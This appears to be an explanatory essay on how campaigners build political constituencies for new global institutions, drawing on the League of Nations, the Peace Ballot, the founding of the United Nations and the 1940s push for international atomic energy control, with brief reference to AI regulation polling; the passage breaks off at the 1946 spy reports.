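# Building public support for new global institutions, from the League of Nations to the control of artificial intelligence

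## What a constituency for a global institution is

A global institution is a standing body with worldwide membership or aims and its own powers, such as to inspect, judge, license or enforce. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, and the United Nations, founded at the end of the Second, are the best-known examples. Campaigners have also asked for bodies that governments never created. In the 1940s some wanted an international authority over atomic energy, and others wanted a world federation with its own law on war and arms. Since 2023 several groups have campaigned for international limits on artificial intelligence.

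States create a global institution by treaty. Governments negotiate and sign a text, and each state must then ratify it, giving the domestic approval that makes the treaty binding on that state. Governments can agree on a plan that then fails to win approval at home, as the League of Nations did in the United States Senate. For more than a century, scholars and organisations have therefore tried to build political support for new institutions during the diplomacy, and often well before it.

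The main difficulty for supporters of a new global institution is that they have to organize before it exists. An existing agency has staff, a budget and people who depend on its work, and those people complain when a government threatens it. A proposed inspectorate has no voters or clients. Its supporters have to come from the states that would give up some freedom of action to it, and they have to ask their own governments to do so. The benefits, such as avoiding a war, are spread thinly over everybody, while the losses fall on people who can see them coming, such as a general who would give up a weapon or a company that would open its plant to foreign inspectors.

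### More than favourable opinion

A constituency for a global institution consists of people and groups who want the institution, have organised, and can reward or punish the officials who decide on it.

Polls measure only what people want. The university course text *Micromobilization* summarises Klandermans and Oegema's research on the Dutch peace movement's campaign against cruise missiles in the 1980s. Of the people they sampled, 74 percent opposed the missiles and 4 percent went to a large demonstration against them. To attend, a sympathiser needed contact with the movement, acquaintances who were going, some belief that the march would have an effect, and no illness or work in the way. Even a large demonstration gives a government no reason to change course unless the demonstrators can damage its interests later.

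Agreement among experts is also different from a constituency. A thousand physicists who agree that inspectors could detect a hidden reactor can give officials reasons and technical drafts, which officials may badly need, but they cannot remove anyone from office by agreeing. They become part of a constituency when they organise and have something officials want, such as their labour, their public endorsement or influence over other voters.

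A transnational advocacy network, meaning groups in several countries that share a cause, exchange information and apply pressure across borders, comes closer to being a constituency because it is organised. But it may lack influence where it needs it. A network with offices in Geneva and Oslo has no constituency in the capitals of the countries whose weapons or laboratories a treaty would restrict if it has no following there.

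### Salience

Salience is how much an issue affects what a person does politically, regardless of which side they take. It can matter more than the number of people on each side.

Suppose a legislator who backs a treaty faces a challenger who opposes it. Of their 100 voters, 60 favour the treaty and 40 oppose it, but only 5 of the supporters and 15 of the opponents would choose a candidate because of it. The other 80 choose based on taxes, schools or party loyalty, and they split evenly. The legislator receives 40 votes plus 5 and the challenger receives 40 plus 15, so she loses by 45 to 55 even though most voters agree with her on the treaty.

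Now suppose that a campaign spends its money on persuasion and wins over 20 of the lukewarm opponents. Support in the polls rises from 60 percent to 80, but she still loses by 45 to 55, because none of the new supporters chooses a candidate based on the treaty. If the campaign instead gets 12 existing supporters to care enough to vote on the treaty, there are 17 committed supporters and 15 committed opponents. The remaining 68 voters split evenly, and she wins by 51 to 49.

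American gun law is a real case of a popular measure failing. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people, 20 of them children, at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Polls afterwards found that 90 percent of Americans favoured wider background checks on gun buyers, but in April 2013 the Senate failed to pass them. President Obama asked, "How can something have 90% support and yet not happen?" He answered that the other 10 percent stay focused on the issue at election time.

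Because one defeated bill is weak evidence, *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) looks for the mechanism in many Senate votes. Senators serve six-year terms and a third of them face election every two years, so the paper could compare senators close to an election with those further from one on the same vote. As their elections approached, Democratic senators became more likely to vote for gun rights and Republican senators more likely to vote for environmental protection, in each case against their party's usual line. The shift did not appear among senators who were retiring or held safe seats, and it appeared only where the committed minority in the state was neither very small nor very large. On abortion, where both sides have committed minorities of similar strength, the timing of elections made no difference.

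These are votes on domestic regulation, and a treaty may work differently. Still, the environmental result should encourage anyone who wants to build an institution, because a committed minority moved politicians who disagreed with it on an issue that fewer than 3 percent of Americans named as the country's most important problem. But no single-issue group opposed that minority, and a treaty that takes weapons or business away from somebody will probably face such a group. Campaigners also cannot assume that a committed minority already exists for their cause. Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) tested a new way of identifying "issue publics", voters who care deeply about one topic and have settled views on it, and concluded that these publics exist but are smaller than scholars had presumed.

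### The two-level game

What legislators and other domestic groups will accept shapes a treaty from the start of negotiations. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described negotiation between governments as a game played at two tables at once. At the international table, which he calls Level I, negotiators bargain towards a tentative agreement. At the domestic table, Level II, each side's constituents decide whether to ratify it. They can only accept or reject the agreement, because any amendment would reopen the international talks. Putnam calls the set of Level I agreements that a side's constituents would ratify its "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the sides' win-sets overlap.

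In another invented case, two states negotiate over how much access to give international inspectors, on a scale from 0 (no access) to 10 (any site at any time). The people who must approve the agreement in state A regard anything below 4 as worthless, while those in state B regard anything above 6 as an intrusion. The negotiators can therefore agree on any point from 4 to 6. If a constituency for inspection grows in B, so that politicians there could survive a vote for 8, the range widens to 4 through 8. If a hostile constituency grows instead and lowers B's limit to 3, no agreement is possible, even if the negotiators get on well.

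Besides opinion, the size of a win-set depends partly on what constituents expect to happen without a deal and on the voting rules. Constituents who expect to do well enough under the status quo reject more deals, and Putnam expected general support for international agreements to be weaker in large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States. Recent evidence on AI is consistent with this. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation to national, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans showed no clear preference. When a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the US Senate, 34 of the 100 senators can block it, so supporters need strength in many more states than opponents do.

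A narrow win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that he would like to concede more but could never get it through at home. During the Panama Canal talks, American officials warned the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the result. But a narrow win-set also makes partners wary, because a government may sign in good faith and then fail to win approval at home. Putnam calls this "involuntary defection", to distinguish it from cheating.

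Putnam's model has two sides, but a global institution needs many. Each additional state whose consent is essential can shrink the range of agreements acceptable to all, and can enlarge it only if it brings something to trade. So a constituency in one country, however large, cannot make up for the lack of one in another country whose participation is required.

### The public and the officials

A campaign for a global institution has to persuade the people who ratify the agreement. Putnam uses "ratify" broadly, for any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out an agreement, so these people may be voters, ministries, unions or armed forces. In 1930, for example, interpreters of Japan's constitution read it as giving the military a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty, so a campaign for the treaty would have needed to persuade military leaders.

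Persuading elites means changing the minds of officials, legislators, party leaders, experts and others with direct access to a decision. It can work quickly and without publicity. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to lift controls on its oil prices. Putnam's research suggested that the bargain was possible because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted, for domestic reasons, what foreigners were demanding. Foreign pressure then helped those minorities prevail over their colleagues, and nobody had to persuade the German public first.

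Mass persuasion works more indirectly, by changing what officials expect to gain or lose. It becomes necessary when ratification depends on votes, or when the officials themselves are the obstacle. In early 1987, European publics were readier than their leaders to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's "double-zero" arms proposal. Such support does not guarantee a deal, because a leader can refuse one that the country would ratify. Refusal threatens the leader's hold on office only if the deal's supporters care enough about the issue and are organised.

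Publicity can also backfire. Politicising an issue often brings in groups who worry less about the cost of having no agreement, which narrows the win-set. Putnam gives this as one reason why diplomats value secrecy. Woodrow Wilson instead sought public support for the Versailles Treaty by touring the United States in 1919, but the Senate rejected it. A campaign that begins with sympathetic officials may therefore make agreement harder by going to the public, but if it relies only on those officials, it may have nobody to defend the agreement when they leave office.

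### Four tasks

Every campaign for a global institution has to persuade people, organise them, win their support for a specific design, and keep that support through ratification and afterwards. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

Gaining agreement means convincing people that the problem is real and that an international body is a sensible answer. Sociologists call this consensus mobilisation and distinguish it from action mobilisation, which means getting people to act. *Micromobilization* reports that after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, only 13 percent of the residents who shared the goals of a local protest organisation took part in its activities. The most common reason the others gave, at 26 percent, was that they did not know the organisation existed.

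Organisers often recruit through organisations that people already belong to. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 drew on Black churches, which already had meeting places, money and trusted leaders. Such organisations matter even more for a distant institution with no members of its own. But a church or union has other business, and may drop the cause when that business becomes urgent.

Getting people to support a specific design is hard because those who agree on "peace" or "control" may want incompatible things. In 1919, some Americans opposed the Versailles Treaty as too harsh on the defeated powers, while others opposed it as too lenient. A campaign can avoid such quarrels by staying vague, but then it cannot know which supporters will remain when negotiators produce a text.

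Supporters who are too firmly attached to one version of an agreement can make any agreement impossible, as Putnam illustrates with two possible agreements, A and B. If 45 percent of constituents would accept only A, another 45 percent only B, and the remaining 10 percent either, each agreement beats no agreement by 55 to 45. If 90 percent would accept only A, then only A can pass, and no agreement is possible if a foreign government rejects it. A campaign therefore needs supporters who will insist on an institution's essential powers and accept compromise on the rest.

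Support can fade before people act on it. In a study of a Dutch petition against cruise missiles, 18.2 percent of those who had said they would sign changed their minds within several months, mostly because they lacked commitment and support from people around them. Of those who did not change their minds, 14.8 percent never signed. In total, about 30 percent of those who had intended to sign did not. Winning a treaty usually takes years and requires more from supporters than a signature.

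An institution still needs public support after its treaty is in force. *Why Comply?* (2005) uses a game-theoretic model to show that a government's decision to comply reflects how much electoral leverage domestic constituencies have and how well informed they are. An institution can therefore strengthen its supporters by publishing what governments do, but it can also rouse its opponents. Duck of Minerva's *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013), a commentary on a working paper by the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin, stresses that those who stand to lose from compliance matter as well as those who want it. Membership does not guarantee lasting support either. In 2016 the United States began to obstruct appointments to the dispute settlement system of the World Trade Organization, which it had helped to found two decades earlier.

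## From the League of Nations to the United Nations, 1915 to 1945

Americans began to organise for a league of nations almost two years before their country entered the First World War. On 17 June 1915 they founded the League to Enforce Peace at a meeting in Philadelphia, with William Howard Taft, a former Republican president, as its leader. The founders wanted countries to use force together against any state that went to war without first trying to settle its dispute. According to *Peace Campaign Abroad* (1915), a newspaper report from that August, they would give no prominent part to advocates of peace at any price.

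### The League to Enforce Peace

*A History of Global Governance* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) describes the programme's four parts. Members of the future league would take legal disputes to a court and political disputes to a council of conciliation. They would jointly use military force against any member that went to war before submitting its dispute, and international conferences would codify international law. A member that had gone through the whole procedure could still go to war. Some American internationalists thought even this programme went too far. The World's Court League, which American Foreign Relations' *Internationalism World War I* ranks as their second most influential organisation, wanted a court that could not compel states to appear before it or obey its rulings.

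Taft's organisation began by approaching people who had access to the government. Georgetown University Library's *William Howard Taft and the League to Enforce Peace* describes a letter in which Taft invited Richard Crane, private secretary to the secretary of state, to a meeting at the Willard Hotel in Washington in May 1916. President Woodrow Wilson spoke at the meeting and endorsed the idea of an association of nations. The organisation also grew to 300,000 members. In February 1919, while the Paris peace conference was drafting the League's constitution, the Covenant, Taft's organisation held regional congresses in cities such as Kansas City and Atlanta. The Harvard Crimson's *Pres Lowell to Tour for League* reported that the congresses' resolutions would go to Versailles and to the United States Senate. In May the suffragist Anna Howard Shaw addressed further conventions, usually after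 Taft or A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, had explained the draft. She cancelled her early summer engagements to save her strength for the ratification campaign, but died before it began.

The campaigners had much less influence over the Covenant's text. A commission of 19 discussed it for ten days in February, mostly in the evenings after the main sessions of the peace conference. Lopez-Claros and colleagues note that internationalists had worked for a court for years, but Wilson had already struck it out of an earlier American plan. Article 10 of the Covenant committed members to protect one another's territory and independence against outside attack. Taft's organisation had asked its supporters to back a narrower duty to try a court or a council before fighting.

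### The Senate votes of 1919 and 1920

The Covenant formed part of the Treaty of Versailles, so senators could not approve one without the other. William Borah, a Republican, objected to the League itself. He expected its boycotts and blockades to turn disputes into wars, and thought enforcement would fall mostly on four powers, including the United States. Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the Republican majority and chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, offered to accept membership with 14 reservations. One removed any obligation under Article 10 to send troops or ships without the approval of Congress. Wilson refused because he thought the reservations would cripple a League that was already weak.

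On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty with Lodge's reservations attached by 55 votes to 39, and then without them by 53 to 38. On 19 March 1920 it voted again on a version with reservations. The vote was 49 in favour and 35 against, seven short of the two thirds needed.

Only 12 of the 35 senators who voted against the treaty in March were Republicans who would accept no version of the League. The economist Irving Fisher (1924), who supported the League, blamed the defeat on the propaganda of this "small band of irreconcilables". But the other 23 opponents were Democrats, most of them loyal to Wilson, who had told them to reject the reservations. If seven of those Democrats had voted for the treaty, it would have passed by 56 to 28. The outcome resembles Putnam's example of agreements A and B, in which most people want some agreement but too many insist on their own version.

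The League to Enforce Peace could not resolve this, because it had members on both sides. Taft came to favour compromise reservations in the summer of 1919, while other supporters of the League stood by Wilson. The organisation's Republicans also did not make their votes depend on the issue. Hays (1955), who was the party's chairman at the time, recalls in *The Memoirs of Will H. Hays* that 31 leading Republicans declared for the League in the form that Taft's organisation had endorsed. They did so in October 1920, during the presidential campaign, and told voters that electing Warren Harding, the Republican candidate, was the best way to get the United States in. Harding won and kept it out, and the people who had vouched for him did not punish him. By the definition used here, the League to Enforce Peace had the members and the organisation of a constituency, but it could not punish the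 officials who made the decision.

### The League of Nations Union

Britain was a founding member of the League, so British campaigners had the different task of keeping their government committed to an institution that already existed. Two wartime societies merged to form the League of Nations Union, which had 407,000 members in 1931 and 396,184 at the end of 1934. According to *Democratizing British Foreign Policy* (McCarthy, 2010), more than a million people belonged to it for at least a year between 1918 and 1933.

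Local branches of the League of Nations Union ran study circles, including seven in Hampstead by 1920. They also drew on organisations that people already belonged to, much as the Montgomery boycott later drew on churches. In 1932 the Union had 3,624 "corporate members", organisations that paid a pound a year, and over 70 percent of them were Anglican or Nonconformist congregations. The Conservative minister Samuel Hoare remembered meetings that began and ended with prayers and hymns.

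One branch supplied the idea for the Union's best-known campaign, the Peace Ballot. In January 1934 G. J. A. Boorman, a newspaper editor and leading member of the branch in Ilford, east of London, polled local residents with the help of about 500 volunteers. According to *The Peace Ballot*, the organisers' own history (Livingstone, Johnston and colleagues, 1935), residents voted by 21,532 to 3,954 to stay in the League. But they rejected, by 18,498 to 5,898, Britain's existing promise under the Locarno Treaty to help France or Germany if one attacked the other.

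Lord Robert Cecil, the Union's president, decided to repeat the exercise nationally. A committee of 38 societies ran it, with support from the Labour and Liberal parties. The Conservative Party left the decision to its local branches. The committee dropped the Locarno question and asked about "a nation" attacking "another". It also separated economic from military measures, so that people opposed to all use of force could answer yes to economic measures. Livingstone and colleagues acknowledge that the new wording produced large majorities in favour, where the earlier wording had produced a large majority against.

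Half a million volunteers, most of them women, then delivered forms to households between November 1934 and June 1935 and returned to collect them. Each volunteer typically visited 30 to 40 houses. Everyone over 18 could vote. The headquarters spent £12,000, at a time when a general election cost the party headquarters about £500,000. The final total was about 11.6 million votes. The table shows the results shortly before the count closed, when the total was 11,559,165.

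| Question, shortened | Yes | No | Yes, as share of yes and no answers | Yes, as share of all forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Should Britain remain in the League? | 11,090,387 | 355,883 | 97% | 96% |
| 2. All-round reduction of armaments by international agreement? | 10,470,489 | 862,775 | 92% | 91% |
| 3. All-round abolition of national military and naval aircraft by international agreement? | 9,533,558 | 1,689,786 | 85% | 82% |
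| 4. Ban on making and selling arms for private profit, by international agreement? | 10,417,329 | 775,415 | 93% | 90% |
| 5a. Should other nations combine to stop an aggressor by economic and non-military measures? | 10,027,608 | 635,074 | 94% | 87% |
| 5b. And, if necessary, by military measures? | 6,784,368 | 2,351,981 | 74% | 59% |

About 38 percent of adults took part. The share ranged from 87 percent in Montgomery, in Wales, to under 10 percent in the worst-organised constituencies, and the organisers thought it depended mainly on how good the local committee was. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the other 62 percent. Voters also had to sign the form and hand it to a canvasser. One woman in Maryport gave in at the twentieth visit, when the canvasser told her that the neighbours were watching to see if she would sign. Some of the 11.6 million people who took part no doubt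 cared a good deal about the League, but a signature obtained like this does not show that somebody would change their vote over it.

The fifth question, which asked about economic and then military measures against an aggressor, had the most practical importance. At least 3.2 million people who said yes to economic measures did not say yes to military ones, and many of them left the military part blank. The Conservatives had objected in advance that anyone who said yes to economic measures and no to military ones was recommending a bluff and announcing that it was a bluff.

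### What the Peace Ballot changed

The Spectator (1935) declared that no government would now dare to slight the League. Cecil was more cautious. He pointed out in June 1935 that ministers had been politely sceptical about the League a year earlier but now praised it. He thought the ballot had played a part, though he admitted that the timing did not prove it. On 23 July the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, and Hoare, by then foreign secretary, received Cecil's deputation.

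Within months the government had to act on the subject of the fifth question. Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and Britain joined the League's economic sanctions. In the general election that November, 90 percent of the government's candidates, 90 percent of Labour's and 93 percent of the Liberals' mentioned the League in their election addresses, according to Tom Stannage's study, which McCarthy cites. In December Hoare and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, agreed on a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. When the plan leaked, the public outcry forced Hoare to resign. Even so, the League never extended its sanctions to oil. Italy completed its conquest in May 1936, and the sanctions ended that July.

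Historians and politicians have disagreed about the ballot ever since. Winston Churchill wrote in his war memoirs that the fifth question affirmed a courageous policy, which the government could have followed with overwhelming national support. The historian A. J. P. Taylor also thought that ministers had the backing for firm action and failed to use it. Thompson (1981), in *The Peace Ballot and the Public*, questions whether the vote gave the "plain and decisive" answer that Cecil claimed. Pugh (1980), in *Pacifism and Politics in Britain*, explains the ballot mainly by the domestic politics of parties and pressure groups.

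The ballot probably did more to change what ministers said than what they did. Before the election, ministers had reason to sound supportive of the League, and in December the public could still bring down a minister who had openly abandoned it. Churchill was right that a majority of those who answered had accepted military measures, but they had accepted them only in the abstract. A year earlier, people in Ilford had voted three to one against standing by a specific promise to specific countries. Baldwin could not tell from the ballot how many people would support a war with Italy. He could also pursue a half-hearted policy that few voters could easily tell from a determined one.

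### What the planners learned from 1919

American supporters of the League formed the League of Nations Association in 1923, after the Senate had rejected membership. By the late 1930s its director was Clark Eichelberger, an organiser and lobbyist, and its president was James Shotwell, a historian who had been at the Paris conference. In 1939 the two men founded a research arm, the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace. *The UN Association-USA* (Wurst, 2016), a sympathetic history of the movement, describes their overriding aim as avoiding the failures of the first League. At home, this meant winning over Congress and the public across party lines before there was a treaty to vote on.

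Franklin Roosevelt, who met Eichelberger eight times between 1936 and 1944, wanted the same but feared the isolationists. He passed ideas to Eichelberger, who could propose them publicly without the president having to answer for them. In 1942 the State Department secretly brought both men into its own planning. Eichelberger toured the country speaking to local chapters without telling them that the government was already drafting the organisation he was asking them to support. By March 1943 the planners had a draft with a general assembly, a security council, a court, and economic and trusteeship councils. Roosevelt had insisted that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China have special policing powers.

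The campaigners then turned to Congress. The League of Nations Association was tax-exempt and could not campaign for bills, so in July 1943 its leaders created a separate, taxable body, the United Nations Association. That summer it arranged for members of Congress, among them Senator Harry Truman, to speak in 29 states in favour of a world organisation. It most wanted the Senate to pass a resolution, sponsored by four senators from both parties, that called for a United Nations military force. Tom Connally, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, kept that resolution in committee and offered a vaguer one of his own. The House passed a one-sentence resolution by J. William Fulbright in September, and the Senate passed Connally's in November. The Senate had now endorsed a world organisation two years before the vote on a treaty, but in terms that committed senators to very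 little.

From August to October 1944, officials of the four powers met at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, and turned the plans into joint proposals. The State Department then set out to win public support for them. It put the poet Archibald MacLeish, until then the Librarian of Congress, in charge of public relations, printed the proposals in bulk, and sent officials to explain them to clubs, churches and unions. Secretary of State Edward Stettinius appeared in a short film about them, *Watchtower over Tomorrow*. Citizens' groups held a "Dumbarton Oaks Week" in April 1945, just before the founding conference opened in San Francisco. Wilson, by contrast, had begun his speaking tour only after the treaty was signed and the Senate was already divided over it.

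The government also brought its potential critics to the conference. Wilson had taken no senators to Paris, but Roosevelt chose Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican, for the American delegation. The State Department invited consultants to the delegation from 42 national organisations, including the main union federations, the Chamber of Commerce, the American Legion, the Federal Council of Churches, the American Jewish Committee and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP).

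### Who shaped the Charter

The consultants' supporters credit them above all with the human rights provisions of the United Nations Charter. The Dumbarton Oaks proposals had mentioned human rights only once, in a passage on economic and social cooperation. On 2 May 1945 a group of consultants, led by Frederick Nolde of the Federal Council of Churches and Joseph Proskauer of the American Jewish Committee, urged Stettinius to press for more, including a commission on human rights. The American delegation took up the request. Article 68 of the Charter requires such a commission, and Articles 1, 55, 62 and 76 also refer to human rights. The consultants also claim credit for Article 71, which lets the Economic and Social Council consult non-governmental organisations.

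The timing supports the claim, since the commission was missing from the earlier text and appeared soon after the consultants asked for it. But several governments, particularly in Latin America, also wanted stronger language on rights, and American planners had considered the subject during the war. The consultants got less where their demands conflicted with the interests of the great powers. The NAACP's consultants, who included W. E. B. Du Bois, asked for a commitment to end colonial rule, but the Charter promised most colonies only progress towards self-government. Article 2(7) kept the UN out of matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, which limited what the new commission could do about segregation in the American South.

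The opposite reading is that the government manufactured consent for a design the great powers had already fixed. There is good evidence that the design was fixed. Roosevelt's special role for the four powers was in the draft before the United Nations Association existed, and no citizens' group changed it. When smaller states attacked the veto at San Francisco, Connally tore up a copy of the draft in front of them to show what would happen if they won. The government also had willing helpers. The historian Andrew Johnstone, whom Wurst quotes, found that an earlier committee of Eichelberger's often acted as "a propaganda agency" for Roosevelt's foreign policy.

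However, "manufactured" is too strong a word for people who had argued for a world organisation since 1923, when no administration was paying them to. Some of them also helped design it, though as experts inside the State Department. Eichelberger credited Shotwell with much of the first draft, but Shotwell was his closest colleague, and the historian Stephen Schlesinger gives more credit to Leo Pasvolsky, an official in the department. The organised public mattered most in getting the Charter approved, because it gave senators of both parties reason to think that voting for it was safe. It also won additions to the Charter that the great powers could accept without giving up much.

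On 28 July 1945 the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. Publicity does not explain the whole change since 1920, because another world war had discredited isolationism and the text was easier to accept. The Charter was separate from any peace settlement, so people could support it without defending the terms imposed on Germany. Lodge had wanted to keep the United States from being drawn into enforcement against its will. The veto protected it from that, and under Article 43 the United States would supply troops only through a special agreement that it had to ratify separately. These safeguards disappointed Americans who were already demanding that the new organisation become a federation, but they left senators with little reason to ask for reservations.

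## The atomic scientists and the control of atomic energy, 1945 to 1949

Nine days after the Senate approved the United Nations Charter, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Most of the people who wrote the Charter had not known that such a weapon was nearly ready, and they had given the new organisation no special powers over it. Within eight months, State Department consultants had recommended an international authority to control the world's uranium. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which draws lessons for artificial intelligence, points out that no other weapon of the 1940s attracted such radical proposals.

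In 1944, before the first atomic bomb had been built, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and negotiate international control of atomic energy before an arms race began. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr made his case in private, and neither leader took his advice. Other scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, warned the government that its monopoly would not last long, but secrecy rules stopped them from telling the public.

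### From the laboratories to Washington

After Hiroshima, scientists at Los Alamos, Chicago, Oak Ridge and other project sites formed local associations to explain the bomb to the public and argue for international control. But the May-Johnson bill, introduced in Congress in October 1945 with the War Department's support, soon took up much of their time. It would have given the armed forces a large part in running atomic energy at home and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Many scientists had disliked working under military rules during the war and did not want to keep doing so in peacetime.

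The local associations sent members to Washington to oppose the bill. In November they combined as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon admitted other scientists and became the Federation of American Scientists. The historian Jessica Wang, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that thirty-odd scientists went to Washington between October and December and gained influence "in excess of their numbers". They met legislators, gave interviews and radio talks, and spoke at public meetings. They had more to bargain with than most campaigners, because legislators needed somebody to explain atomic energy to them and the government needed physicists to staff its laboratories.

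They also worked through existing organisations, as the League of Nations Union had done with churches. A National Committee on Atomic Information linked the Federation to about 60 national bodies, including unions, churches and women's organisations. In December the Chicago association began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

In March 1946 the Federation published *One World or None*, a book of essays that sold about 100,000 copies at a dollar each. *JFK, One World or None* (Wofford and Daley, 2014) describes the book's contents. The radar scientist Louis Ridenour called his essay "There Is No Defense", and the physicist Edward Condon warned that saboteurs could use atomic bombs. Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, asked whether a world government could be established without a third world war first. General Hap Arnold, the wartime head of the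 Army Air Forces, and the columnist Walter Lippmann also contributed.

That May, Albert Einstein became chairman of a new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, whose main job was to raise money. He appealed by telegram for $200,000 to fund a national campaign, and by early 1947 he was asking for $1 million. The committee used its funds to support the *Bulletin* and other educational work.

The campaigners agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Some wanted an agency with powers over atomic energy alone. Others, like the later United World Federalists, thought only a world government could prevent atomic war. *One World or None* could frighten readers without making clear which proposal they should ask their senators to support.

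### What Americans told the pollsters

Zaidi and Dafoe report surveys from September 1945 in which about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries, and about 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. If both figures are right, at least 60 percent held both opinions.

These opinions are compatible, since someone who expects a rival to work out the secret in five years may still prefer a five-year lead to none. But the answers were bad news for the scientists, who spent much of that autumn explaining that other countries would soon have the bomb. Nine in ten Americans already believed this, and most of those who did still did not want to share the secret.

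Polls in October found that only 17 percent supported international control through the UN Security Council. Yet 67 percent wanted the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, France, China and other countries to "agree that atomic bombs should never be used as a war weapon". At least half of the public therefore wanted this agreement but did not support Security Council control.

Americans would have given up much less under a joint promise not to use the bomb than under control through the Security Council. With the promise, the United States would have kept its bombs, its factories and its secret, while Security Council control implied giving up some of these to a body in which the Soviet Union had a veto. The difference resembles the one between the League and the Locarno promise in the Ilford poll of 1934.

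The 17 percent does not measure support for the international authority that the State Department's consultants later recommended, because nobody had yet proposed it. The 67 percent does not measure that support either, because the question did not mention inspectors or foreign ownership of American plants. Many respondents probably had only a vague idea of what they were accepting or rejecting. Eberhart (1947) reported on a national survey in which most people opposed UN control of the bomb, largely because they thought it meant giving the secret away. Many of them did not know what the United Nations was.

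Control of the bomb was also a low priority for the public. In October 1945 Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem for the coming year. Jobs came first, with 42 percent, and only 2 percent named control of the atomic bomb. A senator could reasonably conclude that few voters would choose a candidate based on the issue.

Fear of the bomb did not make Americans more willing to give it up. Time reported a later Gallup poll in which 55 percent thought that developing the bomb had been a good idea, down from 69 percent in September 1945. But over a similar period, support for continuing to make bombs rose from 61 percent, in May 1946, to 70 percent. When a campaign persuades people that a weapon is terrible, some will conclude that their own country needs it.

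### Truman's early commitment

On 15 November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. They argued that the bomb was uniquely destructive, that no adequate defence against it was possible, and that no country could keep a monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe, following the historian Gregg Herken, write that domestic pressure forced Truman to commit to the principle before his secretary of state, James Byrnes, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return.

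Since no majority wanted to share the secret, this pressure probably came from organised groups, such as the scientists and the supporters of the United Nations, and from a wider feeling that the government ought to do something about the bomb. A declaration of principle could satisfy both without giving anything away. The reasoning also came only partly from the scientists' public campaign. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the government's wartime research, had already advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and had suggested international inspection.

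In December Byrnes went to Moscow, where the Soviet government agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Byrnes had not consulted several powerful and sceptical members of Congress, a mistake Roosevelt had avoided over the Charter. The members felt slighted and worked against his policy.

### An authority over uranium

The United States now needed a plan to present to the UN commission. In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, and the committee appointed a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power enterprise, chaired the board. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, taught the other consultants the physics and drafted much of their report. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known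 as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants rejected both a simple ban on atomic weapons and a ban that relied on inspection alone. Bombs and power stations need much the same materials, so if countries could lawfully mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector would have to find out whether some of the ore was going to a secret factory. The consultants thought it much easier to detect an activity that should not be happening at all.

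The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations control every intrinsically dangerous activity. The Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and own the plants that made plutonium or enriched uranium. It would also be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives, so that no government could get ahead of it. Any such mine or plant run by anyone else would then by itself be a warning sign. Countries and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as medical research and some power generation.

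The Authority could not defend its plants against the army of the country they stood in. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones within reach. The plan could not guarantee that a seizure would be prevented, but it would give other countries time to respond. The American delegate to the UN commission later estimated that a country might need 12 months to make a bomb after seizing a plant, or less if it had prepared in secret.

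Part of the plan depended on a technical mistake. The consultants believed that producers could "denature" reactor fuel by adding material that was difficult to remove and made the fuel useless for bombs until it was removed. Private power stations could then use the fuel with little supervision. Readers questioned this, and the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) announced that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had convened scientists to examine how much safety denaturing provided. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the kind of denaturing the report required is not possible.

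The transition raised a harder political problem. The United States would release information and hand over plants in stages, and would eventually have to stop making bombs, but Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not specify when. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign geologists while the United States still had bombs and could make more. The Americans also saw a risk to themselves. The committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save another country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme.

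The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946 as a basis for public discussion and sold it for 20 cents a copy. The scientists now had a specific institution to campaign for, and most of them supported it.

### The spy reports and the McMahon Act

In February 1946, while the consultants were still at work, newspapers and broadcasters revealed that Soviet spies had been gathering atomic information in Canada and the United States. Public and official support for international control fell sharply. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Groves may have been the confidential source for some of these stories, though the leak may instead have come from the FBI or elsewhere in the Justice Department. The stories helped those who wanted the military to control atomic energy.

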